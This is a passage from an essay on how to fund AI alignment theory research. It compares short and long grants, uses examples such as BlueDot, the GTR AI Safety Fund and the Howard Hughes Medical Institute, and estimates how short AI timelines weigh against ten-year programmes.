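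BlueDot trains people and makes grants but does no alignment research itself, and the number of people it trains is easy to count. Still, it shows how general support lets an organisation take on new work. BlueDot began as a training organisation and started making grants at scale only in 2026, a change that would have been harder with money tied to its courses. Yet its own Seed Grants, for new projects and organisations, last only six to twelve months, according to Manifund. Short grants make sense for trying out newcomers, but they mean that researchers may get only short-term funding even when a donor has made a long commitment to the organisation that funds them. Even within a research group, general support gives freedom to whoever runs the group, and an employed theorist may still have to work on the director's plan.

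Germany's GTR AI Safety Fund sounds the most like the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, because it says it funds people rather than set projects. Applicants send a CV and a proposal of one to three pages, and the fund aims to reply within 21 days. *German Tech Investor Jan Beckers Commits €50 Million* (2026) announces the money, which is for reducing risks from advanced AI over the next three to seven years. But that period applies to Beckers's funding of the whole fund, and individual grants could be shorter. The fund hasn't published the size of its grants, and it could meet the commitment by spending between €7 million and €17 million a year on short ones.

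Long grants could remove one of the theorist's disadvantages by saving grantmakers' time. In the model of a busy grantmaker, a theory proposal took 25 hours to judge. The grantmaker would award $6,000 per hour of work with a one-year grant of $150,000, and $18,000 per hour with a three-year grant of $450,000, slightly more than a new recruit at Coefficient has to average. General support would also pay for the accounts and shared tools that overhead limits leave short of money. However, a grantmaker might want to spend more than 25 hours on a commitment three times as large.

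### If very capable AI is only a few years away

The main objection to long-term funding is that the field may not have time for it. If transformative AI arrives sooner than people once expected, as Coefficient Giving now thinks likely, a ten-year programme could produce its theorem long after companies had released the systems the theorem was supposed to make safe. The Howard Hughes results strengthen this objection, because an alignment researcher who received the same terms in January 2027 and followed the same pattern would not start to outperform their peers until 2031 or 2032.

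To estimate how much the delay could matter, suppose that each year there is a fixed chance that very capable AI arrives, and that any alignment research finished after that is useless.

| Chance of arrival each year | A one-year project finishes in time | A five-year project finishes in time | A ten-year project finishes in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% |
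| 30% | 70% | 17% | 3% |

At 20% a year, a ten-year project would have to be worth more than seven times as much as a one-year project to justify the wait, and at 30%, about 25 times as much. These figures don't include the theory's higher chance of failure. The $1.5 million that the theorist would receive over ten years, at $150,000 a year, could also fund urgent work on models that people are using now.

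AI progress also gives funders a reason to delay funding theory. If AI models will soon do in a month what takes a theorist five years, a funder could keep the money and spend it on computing time later. But someone would still have to decide which theorems are worth proving, and a person who has spent two years discarding bad definitions may be much better at that. The same models could help the theorist finish sooner.

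The calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that nothing helps after very capable AI arrives. Governments might delay its use, or the change might be gradual. A funder who is unsure about the timing should probably support a few ten-year programmes in case there is time for them. Even so, the objection is strong enough to make spending most of the field's money on them hard to defend.

This objection is much weaker against the other parts of patient funding. A funder can tolerate a failed first year without making a ten-year grant, and letting researchers change direction matters more when AI is changing quickly. A detailed plan written in 2026 may concern models that hardly anyone uses by 2028, and a researcher who had to follow it would waste the remaining time.

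### Patience over two or three years

In the two-project example, exploring produces fewer useful results than the safe project over one year (0.45 against 0.60), about as many over two, and 12% more over three (2.01 against 1.80). So a three-year grant can be long enough if a year's work shows whether the new approach is sound. But the theorist may well be unable to tell by the end of the second year, in which case a three-year grant will end before exploring has overtaken the safe project.

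A funder could adapt the Howard Hughes terms to this shorter period. The theorist would get $450,000 for three years and could change problems without permission. After a year, a mathematician would ask what the theorist had tried and learned, and give detailed advice, but would not require a result. Near the end of the third year, the funder would decide whether to renew the grant based on the theorist's best one or two pieces of work. If it wasn't renewed, the theorist would get another six months' pay while looking for a job. By contrast, the conditions on part of Resolution's grant depend on hiring and computing needs.

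Long-term commitments become expensive when a programme is failing. Suppose a funder supports ten theorists on these terms, at a cost of $4.5 million before any final six months, and by the end of the first year four of them are plainly getting nowhere. Paying those four for the remaining two years would cost $1.2 million, while stopping with six months' notice would cost $300,000. Keeping the promise would therefore use $900,000 that could support two new theorists for three years.

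If researchers know that a funder may stop supporting them after a year, they have a reason to choose safer problems from the beginning. The funder might also drop the wrong people after only a year. Long-term funding wastes less money when researchers are free to change problems, because a theorist whose idea has failed can spend the rest of the grant on something else. This freedom won't help with a theorist who refuses to give up on a failed idea.

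The Howard Hughes Medical Institute was patient at first, but its two rates of non-renewal imply that about 39% of investigators had lost their appointments by the end of the second term. An alignment funder could be similarly firm at the end of the third year, and before then stop paying only researchers who had stopped working. A theorist's record of counterexamples would help the funder distinguish someone who had stopped working from someone who had tried and failed.
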